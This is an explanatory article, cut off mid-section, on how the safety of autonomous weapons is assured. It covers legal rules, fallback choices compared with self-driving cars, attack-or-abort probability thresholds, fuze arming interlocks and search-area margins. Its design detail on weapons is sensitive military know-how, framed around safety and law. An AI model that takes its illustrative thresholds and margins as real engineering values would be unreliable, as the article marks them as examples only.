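# Safety assurance of autonomous weapons and the fallback behaviour expected of them

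## What an autonomous weapon is and what assuring its safety involves

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which sets United States policy on autonomous weapons, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Safety assurance means showing with evidence, before such a weapon enters service, that it is safe enough to field. Unlike most machines, a weapon is meant to do harm, so safety means, more narrowly, that it applies force only where the commander intended and behaves tolerably when it cannot continue its task.

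States have not agreed on a common definition of an autonomous weapon (US Congressional Research Service, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a definition close to the American one. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) explains that, under this definition, whoever launches the weapon does not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where, whereas the user of a remotely controlled weapon chooses all three. Evidence that an autonomous weapon is safe therefore has to cover situations that nobody has yet seen.

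A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without guidance after launch, can qualify if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the missile's seeker finds only the chosen target when it switches on. The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a selected group, but not a model of tank in general. The same hardware is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator sends it against that formation, but autonomous when sent against any tank of that type, wherever it may find one.

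This wording may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that assigns targets to many munitions at once, as well as the munition itself. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update.

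### Autonomy by function

Autonomy is a property of a weapon's individual functions, not of the whole weapon. The functions that matter most here are navigation, target recognition and release. Release means firing or, for a munition that is its own warhead, the final dive. A weapon can be automatic in one function and manual in another. For example, an armed drone may fly itself while a distant operator picks the target and fires. A simple device can be highly autonomous in its targeting, and most of the autonomous weapons that the ICRC described in 2019 used rule-based software without machine learning.

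The usual terms for the person's role refer to a loop. A human *in* the loop must act before each attack can go ahead. A human *on* the loop supervises the weapon, which proceeds unless they stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can step in after activation.

| Weapon type | Movement | Choice of target | Release | Human's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone | Machine may fly, person supervises | Person | Person | In the loop |
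| Border sentry gun | Fixed post or vehicle mount | Machine | Person authorises | In the loop |
| Air defence system in autonomous mode | Mostly static | Machine | Machine, unless a person stops it | On the loop |
| Anti-radar loitering weapon in autonomous mode, unsupervised | Machine | Machine | Machine | Out of the loop |

Such weapons predate the present debate. A survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC cites, counted 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting by 2017, and 49 of them met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS nonetheless writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", and later in the same paper that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the confusion comes from differences in how much autonomy is required. CSIS has in mind a drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates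 without satellite signals and decides how to strike, whereas the US definition requires only that the weapon itself select and engage the target.

Officials also use the loop terms loosely. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. In the terms above, that moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. When asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

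### A worked example and the safety vocabulary

A hypothetical weapon helps explain the remaining terms. It is a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. It has a radio link to an operator and searches a 10 km by 10 km area (100 square kilometres) for armoured vehicles for up to 30 minutes. It checks its own inputs every 30 seconds, or 60 times in a full flight. All numbers given for this weapon are illustrative.

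This munition is autonomous under the US definition because the operator gives it a class of target rather than a particular column of vehicles. The operator is on the loop while the link holds, because they can call off an attack, and out of the loop if the link drops, even though the munition itself has not changed.

A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, such as recognition software confusing a bus with an armoured personnel carrier. *Risk* combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Suppose, again for illustration, that the munition attacks a bus by mistake once in 1,000 flights. Over 200 flights, the chance of at least one such attack is about 18 per cent. The probability for a single flight is therefore of little use without the number of flights the army plans to make.

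The *operating envelope* is the set of targets, places, times, weather and threats for which engineers designed and tested the weapon. For the munition, it might be armoured vehicles on open farmland, by day, in clear air. An *anomaly* is an input, fault or situation outside that envelope, such as snow on the fields, a cracked lens or a column of refugees on the road. The *fallback* is what the weapon is designed to do when it cannot safely continue its task. The munition might stop searching and fly to empty ground.

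An *unintended engagement* is an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense also includes unacceptable collateral damage in the term. Destroying the intended tank can therefore still be an unintended engagement if the blast harms bystanders more than the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

A weapon that rarely fails is not necessarily safe, because it may still be unpredictable. Reliability measures how often a weapon fails, while predictability is how well a person can foresee what it will do in a given circumstance. The ICRC gives the example of an anti-radar loitering weapon that detects and attacks the right radar signature every time. Its user still does not know which radar it will hit, where, or whether civilians will be nearby.

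### How such weapons fail

The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as designed. The directive contains an open-ended list of causes:

- human error;
- faulty interaction between person and machine;
- malfunctions;
- degraded communications;
- errors in the software code;
- enemy cyber-attack, or enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain;
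- jamming (drowning a signal in noise), spoofing (feeding in false signals), decoys and other enemy countermeasures;
- situations on the battlefield that nobody anticipated.

Several of these involve no broken part. A good decoy, for example, can fool a munition that is working properly. Testers also can't measure the rate of enemy action once and then rely on it, because an enemy changes methods when the old ones stop working.

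The same definition limits what assurance has to achieve. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job, not achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. The directive sets no numerical threshold, so somebody must decide what level is acceptable.

People disagree about whether careful engineering can make autonomous weapons acceptably safe. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, makes the sceptical case in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The paper counts a failure as an accident only if it harms people whom nobody meant to harm, or does harm at an unintended time or place. If the invented munition loses its camera and flies home, it has failed without causing an accident.

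UNIDIR's main argument draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the operators cannot see. A tightly coupled system has no slack, so one fault causes the next before anybody can respond. According to the theory, a system that meets both conditions will eventually have serious accidents despite good design and training. UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to meet both, and cites Chernobyl, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig as precedents. A rival theory, high reliability theory, is based on groups such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers, who have fewer accidents than their work would suggest, and attributes their record to organisation, constant training and backups. UNIDIR doubts that the same approach would work for autonomous weapons, because a culture of reliability works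 through people and these weapons operate largely away from them.

Machine learning makes the problem worse because the software derives its behaviour from example data. In 2016, engineers could not formally prove how such software would behave; they could only test it and watch. UNIDIR retells a story, possibly apocryphal, of a program that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. UNIDIR also asks how a weapon that may attack any unidentified moving vehicle would recognise that the situation had changed because an ambulance or a bus full of civilians had arrived. This is the central worry for the invented munition, since the road through its box can fill with other traffic after launch.

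UNIDIR also points out that safety competes with other aims. For example, a commander who wants surprise may order radio silence, which removes the operator's chance to stop an attack. Backups can also cause accidents, because each one adds parts and interactions and may tempt operators to take more risks. The same applies to fallbacks. UNIDIR suggests that fail-safes for autonomous weapons may even prove "a pipe dream". It adds that design choices, including how much testing is enough, reflect the values of the people who make them.

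This is an argument by analogy, since none of the disasters on UNIDIR's list involved an autonomous weapon. Even if accidents are inevitable, an approving official needs to know how often they will occur, and the argument doesn't establish that. There is some direct evidence of accidents. The ICRC notes that air defence systems under human supervision have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. These cases prove that the danger is real, but they don't give an accident rate for a different weapon in a different place.

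### The three legal rules

Using a weapon can break the law even when the weapon works exactly as designed. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to others. Three of its rules matter most here, and A News, a Turkish broadcaster, summarises them in its account of the latest treaty talks.

- **Distinction.** The parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and direct attacks only at the military side.
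- **Proportionality.** They must not attack where the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect.
- **Precautions in attack.** They must take feasible steps to spare civilians, which include checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Image recognition can help with distinction but does little for proportionality, which depends on who is near the target and on the military advantage of destroying it at that moment. A commander can make part of that judgement in advance by choosing a search area with few civilians and keeping the search short, but the judgement is valid only while the situation in that area stays the same. The ICRC agrees that limits on task, place and time make the consequences easier to predict, but it still doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the law outside the narrowest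 scenarios and simplest environments.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument, but did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding.

### Who does what, and in what order

In the United States, five parties do this work. The *developer*, usually a military service with its contractors, designs the weapon to keep failures rare and limited, and to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. *Testers* check the weapon during development and then under realistic operational conditions, including against an adversary who fights back. *Legal reviewers* examine whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, with a preliminary review before formal development and a full one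 before fielding. *Approving officials* decide whether the project may go ahead, and for certain autonomous weapons the Department of Defense requires a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The *commander* must then use the weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. If the testers flew the invented munition only over farmland, an officer who sends it over a town has no test evidence that it is safe to use there.

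The offices that fill these roles are changing. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* singles out two newer bodies, one for developmental testing (a portfolio manager for unmanned systems) and one for operational testing (a joint task force). Reviews are also under time pressure. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 that sets a 10-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum does not cover a loitering munition that hunts vehicles, but there too someone would have to decide whether a software update is material.

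In practice, roles are less clearly assigned than this division suggests. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small and includes early-stage projects and tools that are not weapons. Even so, the answers about monitoring matter, because an assurance case that rests on a fixed operating envelope depends on somebody noticing when the weapon leaves it.

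For the invented munition the task runs in this order:

1. Describe the operating envelope and list the hazards inside and outside it.
2. Choose the fallback for each kind of failure and each phase of flight.
3. Build those responses into the arming, abort and link-loss functions.
4. Check the design against the rules on human control.
5. Establish whether the operator could really step in, with the time and information available.
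6. Build an anomaly detector, the part that judges during flight whether an anomaly is present.
7. Test the detector for misses (anomalies that it fails to flag) and false alarms (normal situations that it flags wrongly).
8. Assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, on which the approving officials can decide.

The developer may have to return to earlier steps. For example, if the tests in step 7 show that the detector misses too many buses, the developer has to shrink the envelope, change the fallback or give the operator more time.

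## Choosing the safe response: how a weapon differs from a car

Designers of self-driving cars have decided that a car that cannot finish its trip should stop. This stable, stopped state is called the *minimal risk condition*, a term from J3016, the standard in which the engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Designers of autonomous weapons must also decide what the machine should do when it cannot carry on, but stopping is seldom an option.

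### The car's answer

The term "minimal risk condition" covers both where the car stops and what it does while stopped (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022). An older definition, repeated in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), mentions only a condition that reduces the risk of a crash. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, has a stricter definition that requires the car to be stable and stopped. It doesn't specify where the car should stop, because the right place depends on the setting and the fault. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might stop on the spot because it can no longer detect what is ahead.

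At Levels 4 and 5 the automated system has to reach this state without help, while at Level 3 a person stands by to take over. According to Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback*, some Level 3 cars can also stop themselves, but only in favourable conditions, such as when there is a clear shoulder alongside. The international standard for these manoeuvres, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), starts with the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

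International rules are now also based on stopping. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The UN texts call the fallback state a "mitigated risk condition". According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a company that sells vehicle security software, a car that needs a standby user must enter this condition by itself if the user does not respond. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space.

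These rules, set out in parallel texts under two treaties, are not yet fully in force. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 treaty voted, all in favour, and that an official expected the regulation to take effect in January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them (at least 13) do. The United States belongs to the other treaty, from 1998. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in that treaty decides how much of the text to adopt into its own law, and must give written reasons if it cannot do so.

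### Why stopping usually works, and two cases where it did not

Most of the danger from a car comes from its motion, and the energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed. Braking removes that energy. A stationary car needs no power to stay where it is, other drivers know how to go around it, and a mechanic can come an hour later. Ending the trip early also rarely matters to anyone else.

Two incidents in San Francisco show what this reasoning leaves out. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over, and the car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). In a recall filing that November, Cruise told the US road safety regulator that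 its collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was.

The software preferred pulling over because it is normally better than stopping in a traffic lane. But pulling over is a manoeuvre with its own dangers, and choosing it safely requires a correct picture of the surroundings. A machine often has to use its fallback when that picture is wrong. The shuttle in BSI's example avoids this problem by halting on the spot, which requires almost no knowledge of the surroundings.

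The second incident began on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation blacked out much of the city, including its traffic lights. Robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stalled at junctions, and Waymo suspended its service that evening. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

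Dozens of cars that stop for the same reason at the same moment can block a city during an emergency, whereas one stopped car is only a nuisance. Anyone who judges a fallback one vehicle at a time will miss this risk. The same is true of judging munitions one at a time when an army launches them in large numbers with identical software.

The new UN rules may not capture either problem. In a comment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE reads the rules as requiring a report when a car fails to reach its mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches that condition in an unsafe place or causes conflicts while there. On that reading, a car that stalls in the middle of a junction has completed its fallback successfully. A companion proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), says that cars must aim to stop somewhere safe whether or not they have a standby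 user.

### What changes for a weapon

A weapon does its worst harm by attacking, not by moving. The nearest equivalent to stopping a car is therefore withholding fire, which a weapon can do while it keeps moving. The designer of a weapon's fallback must decide both whether the weapon may still use force and what happens to the weapon itself, which a car designer can treat as a single decision. If the fallback for the invented loitering munition from the previous section is only "do not attack", the designer still has to decide what happens to the munition.

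The munition cannot stop in the air, so it has to come down somewhere, and the distance it can fly to a safe place shrinks as its battery drains. At an illustrative speed of 100 km/h, it can reach empty ground almost 17 km away with ten minutes of power left, but only about 3 km away with two minutes left. If the nearest suitable ground is 5 km from the far corner of the search area, the munition needs a three-minute reserve and must stop searching after 27 minutes instead of 30. This shortens the search by a tenth on every flight, even when nothing goes wrong, so there is an obvious temptation to cut the reserve.

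Holding fire can also lead to deaths. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship had an automatic close-in gun designed to shoot down missiles in their last seconds of flight, but the crew had left it on standby. A designer who counts only wrongful attacks as failures would record this as a safe outcome because the gun did not fire.

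An enemy has good reason to provoke the fallback, because the side under attack gains whenever a munition aborts its attack. If the munition responds dependably to interference, the enemy can learn how to make it abort. Cars face a milder form of this problem. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. UNIDIR observes that a commander may not want friendly autonomous weapons to act too predictably, since predictable behaviour is easier to counter. But the operator has to know what the weapon will do. A reasonable compromise is to keep the fallback's trigger and destination secret from the enemy while making both entirely predictable to the weapon's own side.

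Choosing a safe response is easier for a car in peacetime than for a weapon. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers automated valet parking, lets a car that only seems to have left its permitted area, perhaps because of a brief positioning error, carry on once it has confirmed that it is inside. The regulation caps the speed at 30 km/h, and nobody is likely to be falsifying the car's position. A munition with the same conflicting position data may be over a town, and the enemy may have caused the discrepancy, so the data agreeing again is not good evidence on its own that the munition is back in its permitted area.

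Finally, a weapon remains dangerous after it stops. A car can wait on the hard shoulder, but a munition that lands intact in a field still holds a live warhead, which a farmer may find months later. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 addresses a similar danger at sea by forbidding torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. An enemy may also recover the weapon and copy its design. Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011 and later showed aircraft that resembled it. A designer may fit a self-destruction device to address both risks, but the weapon still needs an empty place to explode, just as it would to land.

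General guidance on autonomous systems leaves these choices to the developer. SCSC (2022), a set of objectives from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, requires developers to define "acceptably safe behaviour" for the whole machine and expects them to justify that definition for the machine's particular use. There is little agreement even for civilian machines. After a seminar of safety engineers, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) reported in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that the field still needed a common understanding of how much risk to accept when a system leaves its operational design domain, the car industry's name for the operating envelope. UNIDIR based its doubts about fail-safes for weapons partly on a comparison with self-driving cars, which in 2016 combined machine learning with handwritten rules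 and fail-safes. Google had tested its cars over more than two million kilometres and still wanted considerably more testing.

### Safe responses by weapon and phase

The right response also changes during a single mission. Before launch, a weapon can usually stay where it is, as a car does. While it searches, it has not yet chosen a target and can give up the task. Once it commits to a target, it has fewer options with each second, until it passes the *last abort point*, the latest moment at which the attack can still be stopped or diverted. The table illustrates a plausible first choice for five kinds of weapon and is not military doctrine.

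| Weapon | Before launch | Searching | Committed | Final seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | Stay in the launcher, unarmed | Stop looking for targets and fly to empty ground | Break off the dive and climb away | Steer towards the emptiest ground within reach; past the last abort point, nothing helps |
| Ship's close-in gun | Stay on standby and warn the crew | Keep tracking, but let the crew decide whether to fire | Continue only against objects that fly like a missile aimed at the ship | Cease fire if the track turns out to be friendly; rounds already in the air are beyond recall |
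| Torpedo | Stay in the tube | End the run and become harmless | Turn away, then end the run | Turn away if there is still room; a late turn may endanger another ship |
| Armed aircraft | Stay on the ground | Keep weapons locked and fly home | Do not release | After release, divert the missile if its guidance allows |
| Armed ground vehicle | Stay parked with the gun locked | Halt with the gun locked, or withdraw | Cease fire and hold position | Cease fire; rounds already in the air are beyond recall |

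An armed ground vehicle is most like a car because it can stop without falling or sinking, but a halted vehicle with a loaded gun still needs guarding. An armed aircraft can fly home without releasing its weapons because they are separate from the airframe, whereas a loitering munition has its explosive built in and carries it wherever it goes.

For four of the five weapons in the table, the first response to doubt during the search is to give up the task. The close-in gun has to keep tracking, because the missile will arrive whether or not the gun is working properly. Its last abort point is also unusual because it fires a stream of rounds. The crew can interrupt an engagement between rounds, but cannot call back those already fired.

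An otherwise sound fallback can fail because of timing. If the invented munition's final dive takes 15 seconds (again an illustrative figure) and its checks are 30 seconds apart, it can complete the dive between two checks, so an anomaly that appears just before the dive would go unnoticed. If the munition also needs 4 seconds to pull out, the last abort point comes 11 seconds into the dive. The remedy is to add checks tied to the phase of the attack, in addition to the timed ones: one immediately before the munition commits to the dive, and more during the dive while it can still abort.

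### How sure the weapon must be

The most important trigger for a fallback is doubt about the target. A simple calculation shows how much certainty an attack should require. Let p be the probability that the target is valid, H the harm of a wrong attack, L the loss from failing to attack a valid target, and D the harm that aborting does in itself.

If the weapon attacks, the expected harm is (1 − p)H, because the harm H occurs only when the target is not valid. If it aborts, the expected harm is pL + D, because its own side suffers the loss L only when the target was real, while the abort does its harm D either way. Attacking does less harm than aborting when

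(1 − p)H < pL + D,

which rearranges to

p > (H − D) / (H + L).

The units are arbitrary, since only the ratios matter. The following values are illustrative.

| Situation | H | L | D | Attack only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munition with empty ground in reach | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Same munition, forced to come down near houses | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Gun defending a ship | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0.29 |
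| Same gun, where the object may be an airliner | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0.80 |

L is small in the first row because an army that misses one armoured vehicle today can usually attack it tomorrow, and large in the third row because the ship gets no second chance.

The second row implies that a munition with a dangerous abort may attack on weaker evidence. Suppose the probability that the vehicle below is a valid target is 0.90, and an attack therefore carries an expected harm of 2. Aborting over empty ground carries an expected loss of 0.9, so the munition should abort. If the abort itself does a harm of 2, the total rises to 2.9 and the munition should attack under the formula, even though nothing about the vehicle has changed. A developer could therefore lower the threshold simply by designing the abort badly. D should instead be a reason to improve the fallback, for example by choosing a search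 area with empty ground nearby.

The probability p is also easy to overestimate. Suppose one vehicle in ten on the road is armoured, and the recognition software classifies both kinds correctly 95 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 vehicles, the software will correctly label 95 of the 100 armoured ones, but will also label 45 of the other 900 as armoured. A vehicle labelled as armoured therefore has a probability of 95 in 140, or about 0.68, of being a real target. That is far below the 0.95 in the first row, even though the software is 95 per cent accurate. In a crowded area the probability falls further, and outside the operating envelope nobody knows how accurate the software is.

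The formula leaves out bystanders who die in an attack on a real target. If C is that harm, the threshold becomes (H − D) / (H + L − C), provided the denominator is positive. With the munition's first set of values and C = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.98. If C exceeds L + D, attacking does more harm than aborting even when the target is certain to be real.

### Why the law does not leave the matter to this sum

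The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 similarly requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that the enemy is not using normally civilian objects, such as houses and schools, for military action. The logic of that rule extends to a bus but not to a vehicle that is plainly a tank.

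In the formula, a large enough L can justify an attack on almost any evidence. The ship's threshold of 0.29, for example, would permit fire at an object that is probably the wrong one. The protocol's presumptions do not allow this, because the value of destroying a target does not reduce the doubt about what it is. D does not reduce that doubt either, so concern about where the wreckage might land cannot make a probable bus a lawful target.

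Article 57 imposes duties on the attacker throughout the attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, whereas the formula treats p as given. If the munition has time for another pass at a better angle, the law may require that pass even if p is already above the threshold. The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it has special protection or, even when p equals 1, that the attack would break the rule of proportionality.

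The duty to cancel or suspend is the closest thing in law to a required fallback, but it is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. The article does not say to whom the change must become apparent. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol applies the duty above all to those who carry out the attack, which in 1977 meant a pilot or a gun crew. When a munition has lost its link, nobody is in that position. The better reading is that a commander who knows that nobody will be watching must either limit the area and duration tightly enough for the judgement made before launch to remain valid, or use a munition that can reliably detect a change and break off. If the rule were not broken because nothing had "become apparent" to anyone, armies would have an incentive to use weapons that cannot detect changes.

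The protocol sets no numerical threshold for "doubt". If any doubt ruled out an attack, hardly any attack would be lawful, as some governments have said. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption in Article 50 applies only where substantial doubt remains, and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but since July 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has instructed US forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

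The British declaration allows L to count to some extent, since L includes the protection of one's own troops, but it keeps the presumption. The practical way for a designer to combine the legal standard with the formula is to treat the standard as a minimum, so that the formula can raise the required certainty above it but not lower it. Lawyers and commanders then have to set that minimum for each kind of target, and should do so before launch.

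### Should every weapon hold fire when in doubt?

With a single rule for all autonomous weapons, every operator would know what to expect, and testers could check one response instead of many. An error in the detector would usually lead to a missed target instead of a dead civilian. The rule also fits the presumption of civilian status. Its main advantage is that it requires less judgement from software when that software may be malfunctioning. The Cruise car caused its second harm because its software was designed to choose the better of two safe responses.

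The *Stark* is the main argument against shutting down at every unfamiliar input. An enemy could disable a ship's gun designed this way by supplying such an input before firing a missile. The crew would probably come to distrust the gun and switch off its anomaly detector, leaving them less protected against mistakes than they would be with a more tolerant design. UNIDIR describes a similar tension in nuclear forces, whose early warning and launch systems are a compromise between keeping the weapons secure and keeping them ready for use at very short notice.

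But defensive weapons have also hit the wrong targets. In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the close-in gun of the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target; both airmen survived. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. People made that decision, not software, but they believed their ship was in danger, and the same belief lowers the threshold to 0.29. A designer who includes the loss of the ship in the formula therefore has to include the loss of an airliner too, as in the last row of the values above.

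The *Vincennes* case also suggests where a defensive exception can be safe. A missile skimming the waves towards a ship at close to the speed of sound is hard to mistake for anything else, so p is usually high and the low threshold hardly matters. An aircraft at medium height could be many things. A close-in gun with a fault could therefore fall back to a narrower task instead of shutting down. It would engage only objects whose speed, height and course no civilian aircraft could match, and leave everything else to the crew. This would protect the ship against the threat the gun is meant to stop, but not against a slower one, and someone would have to accept that risk.

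The exception needs limits, because almost any weapon can be described as defensive. It should not cover the loitering munition, even if an army says that the munition protects a town by destroying the armoured vehicles advancing on it. Those vehicles are minutes or hours away, other weapons can stop them, and the munition searches for them among civilian traffic, whereas the ship has seconds to respond and often no other defence left. Holding fire is therefore the right default for a weapon that searches for targets. A weapon that guards something may depart from that default only if the threat is immediate, nothing else can stop it, and the developer has defined the permitted targets in advance and tested the weapon against the aircraft and ships it might mistake for them.

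## Building the fallback: arming, abort, self-destruction and loss of link

A fallback depends on several safeguards that act at different points in a mission. First, arming interlocks keep the warhead inert until the weapon is clear of its own crew. In flight, the weapon relies on limits of area and time, an abort function and a procedure to follow if it loses its radio link. Flight termination and self-destruction deal with a weapon that is out of control or has come down unused.

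### Arming interlocks

The fuze sets off the warhead and must also keep it from going off early. Most First World War fuzes had only one safety mechanism. Redington (2024) explains in the US Army briefing *Proving Fuze Safety* that Second World War fuzes introduced a second condition, so a fuze could arm only when two independent physical signs of launch were present.

The American standard MIL-STD-1316, in revision F since 2017, and NATO's STANAG 4187 now cover this. Janow's *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (2012) explained that American fuzes then had to meet both standards and that revision F would absorb the NATO requirements.

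The older revision E, which Integrated Publishing reproduces online, requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, each of which can prevent arming on its own. A different physical environment must release each one, and at least one must respond to something that happens only after the munition starts to move. In the invented loitering munition, one feature might respond to the jolt of launch and the other to sustained airflow at flying speed. Dropping the crate could imitate the jolt but not the airflow. A delay then keeps the warhead unarmed until the munition is a safe distance from the launch crew.

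The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* limits how often this system may fail. In the table, "functions" means that the fuze fires.

| Phase | Fuze arms too early | Fuze functions too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves its launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

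Testers cannot prove the smallest of these rates by firing munitions. If a fuze fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure. Engineers therefore calculate the rate with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine. If two independent failures have probabilities A and B, the probability of an accident is AB when it requires both failures and A + B − AB when either is enough.

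Two safety features that each fail once in 1,000 times will both fail once in a million times, but only if their failures are independent. If extreme cold disables both features once in 10,000 times, the combined rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse, although each feature still looks good on its own. The standard therefore prohibits designs in which one fault can defeat both features. Redington adds that the result depends on the failure rates an analyst assumes, and that an analyst who relies on probabilities below one in a trillion has missed the point of the exercise.

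Redington also describes a shortcut useful for weapons with machine learning on board. The analyst assumes that a software-controlled trigger fails 100 per cent of the time, then checks whether the remaining hardware still meets the required failure rate. If it does, the analyst can prove that the fuze is safe without explaining the software's behaviour. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) achieves the same separation by excluding AI from control of the circuits that release or set off a weapon. The boundary must be drawn carefully because, under the requirements that Janow lists, any software that helps to enable a safety feature, and that the designer cannot isolate, counts as part of the fuze. For example, if the munition's flight computer supplies the airspeed reading, its software has to meet the fuze standard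 too.

These rates apply only until safe separation, or until friendly forces no longer need protection. The invented munition passes that point early in its 30-minute flight. The one-in-a-million rate therefore covers the risk to the people who handle and launch the munition, but not the risk to passengers on a bus in the search area.

A designer can make the interlock more useful by leaving the firing circuit uncharged during the search, charging it only when the munition commits to a dive, and draining it after an abort. This follows the 2021 guide's advice to energise weapons as late as possible. Draining also matters on the ground, because the U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* allows up to 30 minutes for the firing energy to dissipate after the fuze fails or its armed life ends, and a farmer could reach a crashed munition well before then. According to Janow, revision F was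 to replace the fixed limit with a requirement for the shortest practical time.

### Limits on area and time

A commander's choice of search area has no effect unless the munition stays inside it. The munition has to turn back before it reaches the edge, at a distance of at least

m = vt + r + e,

where v is its speed, t the time between position checks, r the distance it needs to turn and e the error in its position. Take a speed of 100 km/h, a turning distance of 100 metres and a position error of 50 metres, all illustrative. If the munition checks its position only every 30 seconds, it can fly 833 metres between checks and needs a margin of 983 metres on every side. That leaves about 65 of the 100 square kilometres to search. With a check every second, the margin falls to 178 metres and the searchable area rises to 93 square kilometres. The 30-second cycle that suits the munition's slower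 checks is therefore much too slow for this one.

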